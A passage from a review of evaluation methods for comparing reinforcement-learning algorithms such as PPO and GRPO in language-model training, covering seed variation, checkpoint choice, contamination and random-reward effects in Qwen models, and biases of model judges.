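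The 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with PPO, also did well in the retest, beating the standard instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six benchmarks. This supports the earlier evidence that PPO can train a good reasoning model, but the retest included no GRPO model with matching data and settings to compare it with.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, continued this work with larger models. They found that published scores were not always too high. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model scored 51.6 per cent on AIME 2024 in their standard test, compared with the published 50.0. The higher score would slightly reduce VAPO's lead if VAPO's score stayed the same. Their retest of Open-RS3 gave 30.9 per cent, close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' result.

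### Several training runs for each method

All these retests used finished models, so they do not measure the variation between training runs. Adding test problems does not remove that variation, because a lucky training run can improve the answers to many problems at once. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) likewise notes that a test on one run per method compares two checkpoints, not the methods that produced them.

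Run-to-run variation differs greatly between experiments. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.44 points on the average of six mathematics benchmarks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports differences of about 2 points between three nearly identical RLOO runs for an agent. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent after fine-tuning with three different seeds.

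The standard formula for the number of runs needed per method is

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
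|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 | 16 | 99 | 393 |

The smallest entries are too low, because nobody can estimate variation from a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also gives 16 and 99 runs for a standard deviation of 5 points, and warns against using variation between test prompts as a substitute for variation between training runs.

The higher-scoring method can easily differ across three runs. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on AIME, using three seeds. GRPO led by 0.1 points with one seed and 0.5 with another, but trailed by 1.0 with the third. With only the third seed, the modification would have looked like a clear improvement.

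In the GenAC experiment, all three VC-PPO runs beat all three GRPO runs. With only three runs of each, this sweep is weak evidence on its own, because if the two methods were equally good, one would still sweep the other in 10% of such experiments. The small variation within each method makes the result more convincing, but a fourth run of each would have helped.

Wei and colleagues also ran each configuration three times in mathematics, where they made 18 comparisons between PPO and GRPO. With so few runs, if the methods were equal, a difference of more than twice its estimated standard error would still occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time, or in about two of the 18 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because all three versions of PPO scored higher than GRPO at each of the three smallest batch sizes.

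### Choosing a checkpoint

Reporting a training run's best checkpoint inflates its score, just as reporting the best of several configurations does. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) scores 24 training runs under different rules for choosing the checkpoint. Choosing each run's best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed training budget, added an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Several leads of less than a point reversed when the rule changed. According to the paper, most work on training with verifiers does not state which rule it used.

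The choice between comparing best checkpoints and final ones matters more when one method is less stable. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), GRPO averaged 56.2 per cent at its best checkpoint and 53.8 at the end, while a new method averaged 61.7 and 61.4. The gap was 5.5 points at the best checkpoints and 7.6 at the end. A GRPO run that collapsed late, as in Search-R1, could look equal to PPO if best checkpoints were compared and much worse if final ones were.

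The final checkpoint is often not the best one, so developers have good reason to choose among checkpoints, but they should not use the test problems to do so. *AIPO* (2026) set aside part of the training data, evaluated every method on it every ten steps, and tested the highest-scoring checkpoint. *DyJR* (2026) had no separate validation set and evaluated checkpoints on the six test benchmarks. The paper warns that choosing a checkpoint this way can inflate scores, although its comparison would have been the same if it had reported step 240 for every run.

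### Random rewards and memorised problems

Most of the mathematics comparisons between PPO and GRPO use Alibaba's Qwen models. That is risky, because some of these models improve even when the reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on AIME 2025.

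*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a successful replication in which rewarding wrong answers also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper adds that the official chat format lowers the Qwen base model's score, so the starting score was probably too low, and training may partly have adapted the model to the format.

Contamination could explain much of the rest, since the pretraining data may have included the test problems. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80 per cent of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer to 58.0 per cent of the MATH-500 problems but to none from AIME 2025, while a Llama model answered 2.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly. A general ability to complete text is unlikely to be the cause, because Qwen models had no consistent advantage on a set of factual questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*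 (2026) links the gains from random rewards to memorised problems and finds the same contamination pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. One alternative is that clipping favours replies the model already tends to write, such as solutions in the style of computer code, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen may still have seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers stronger evidence that memorisation is not the only cause. A version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on prompts that consisted of an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. Its score on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The prompts contained no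 real problem to remember, so training must have brought out an ability that the model already had.

Whatever its cause, this effect can hide differences between algorithms. PPO and GRPO differ in how they turn rewards into advantages, but if almost any reward raises the score, a poor advantage estimate lowers it only slightly. Suppose that 21.4 of Qwen's 29.1 points would come from any reward and only 7.7 depend on correct rewards. A method that gained 25 per cent less from correct rewards would then lose 1.9 points. If the whole gain depended on correct rewards, it would lose 7.3. An algorithm could also appear better because its clipping rule brings out existing abilities more effectively, which is unrelated to whether it uses a critic.

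The BPCO and SAO comparisons are less exposed to contamination because they used AIME 2025. Most of the comparisons use Qwen models. VinePPO is the main exception, since Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath and RhoMath models.

### Language models as judges

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model to compare each reply with one from a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and the original Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts taken from real conversations. At a 50 per cent win rate, the choice of prompts produces a standard error of about 2 points on either test. NVIDIA's 26-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Arena-Hard is far too large to come from the choice of prompts.

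A large gap can still come from the judge's biases. Judges can favour longer replies, and they can score a reply with headings, lists or a confident tone above one with better content. Tu and colleagues note that changing the order of the options or the position of the instructions can shift scores by as much as the reported gains.

AlpacaEval's length control fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the models, instruction difficulty and the difference in reply length. It then predicts the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The correction can be large. In the DPPO experiment, GRPO cut the average reply length by 44 per cent, and its raw win rate rose by 2.8 points while its length-controlled win rate rose by 17.7 points.

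Length control does not correct for formatting, tone or a judge's preference for models like itself. It also cannot fully separate useful detail from padding, because both make a reply longer. Arena-Hard originally had no length control, but its developers later added a correction for both length and formatting. When one method produces very short replies, as PPO did in the Cohere study, a statistical adjustment has little comparable data, and human ratings would be more informative.

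### A controlled study without a critic

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs with Qwen2.5 models at four sizes. The main experiment compared eight algorithms using the same software and training problems. Three were group-relative: SGRPO, which applies GRPO's loss to each token, and two variants, GSPO and CISPO. The other five, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and SimPO (a version of DPO without a reference model), learn from fixed examples or preference pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

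| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO scored 15.7 points below SFT at 1.5B parameters and 9.4 points above it at 7B. Most of the 7B lead comes from the scoring method, which counts only answers in the required format. When other formats are accepted, SimPO scores about 80.9 per cent and SFT about 80.3. Format also explains the low scores at 3B, where accepting other formats raises the starting model's accuracy from 10.7 to 62.9 per cent.

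The differences between methods also depended on the task. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, where SGRPO fell from first place to fourth. The standard error of one MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the MATH ranking could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that SGRPO's advantage on GSM8K did not carry over to MATH, but not that SGRPO was worse than the other methods there.

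Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original. But the experiment would have reliably detected only improvements of about 5.5 points or more, given the variation Li reports for DPO and the strict threshold needed for so many comparisons. The best variant led by 4.1 points, so the result does not show that the variants and the original are equal.

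Some of the runs were less independent than they seemed because the training code did not pass the seed to the component that orders the data. As a result, several methods produced exactly the same accuracy with every seed. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18 per cent with each of three seeds. After Li fixed the bug, its scores had a mean of 49.08 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.61. Zero variation across seeds can therefore indicate a bug rather than stable training.

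Li's software includes PPO, but none of the experiments used it or any other critic-based method. Li tested the group-relative methods only at the two smallest model sizes. The results show that model size, task and scoring can change the ranking of training algorithms. This is a reason to test PPO and GRPO at more than one size, but it is not evidence that their ranking changes.

### What a comparison should report

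Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for training with verifiers. It includes equal sampling budgets in testing, at least three seeds with a measure of their variation, a check for contamination and at least one clean test. A comparison of PPO and GRPO should report somewhat more:

- Every training run's score, with at least four runs per method. If the methods are equal, one will sweep the other in only 2 of 70 experiments with four runs each. A researcher who can afford one run should present the result as a difference between two models.
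- The results for each problem, with at least ten answers per problem on a test as small as AIME, and a confidence interval for the paired difference.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, set before testing and the same for both methods, along with the score at the end of training.
- The prompt, temperature, answer-length limit, scoring rule, software and hardware used in testing.
- Results on at least one model from outside the Qwen family and on problems published after the models' training data was collected.
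- For chat models, raw and length-controlled win rates, average reply lengths, and results from more than one judging prompt with the replies shown in both orders.
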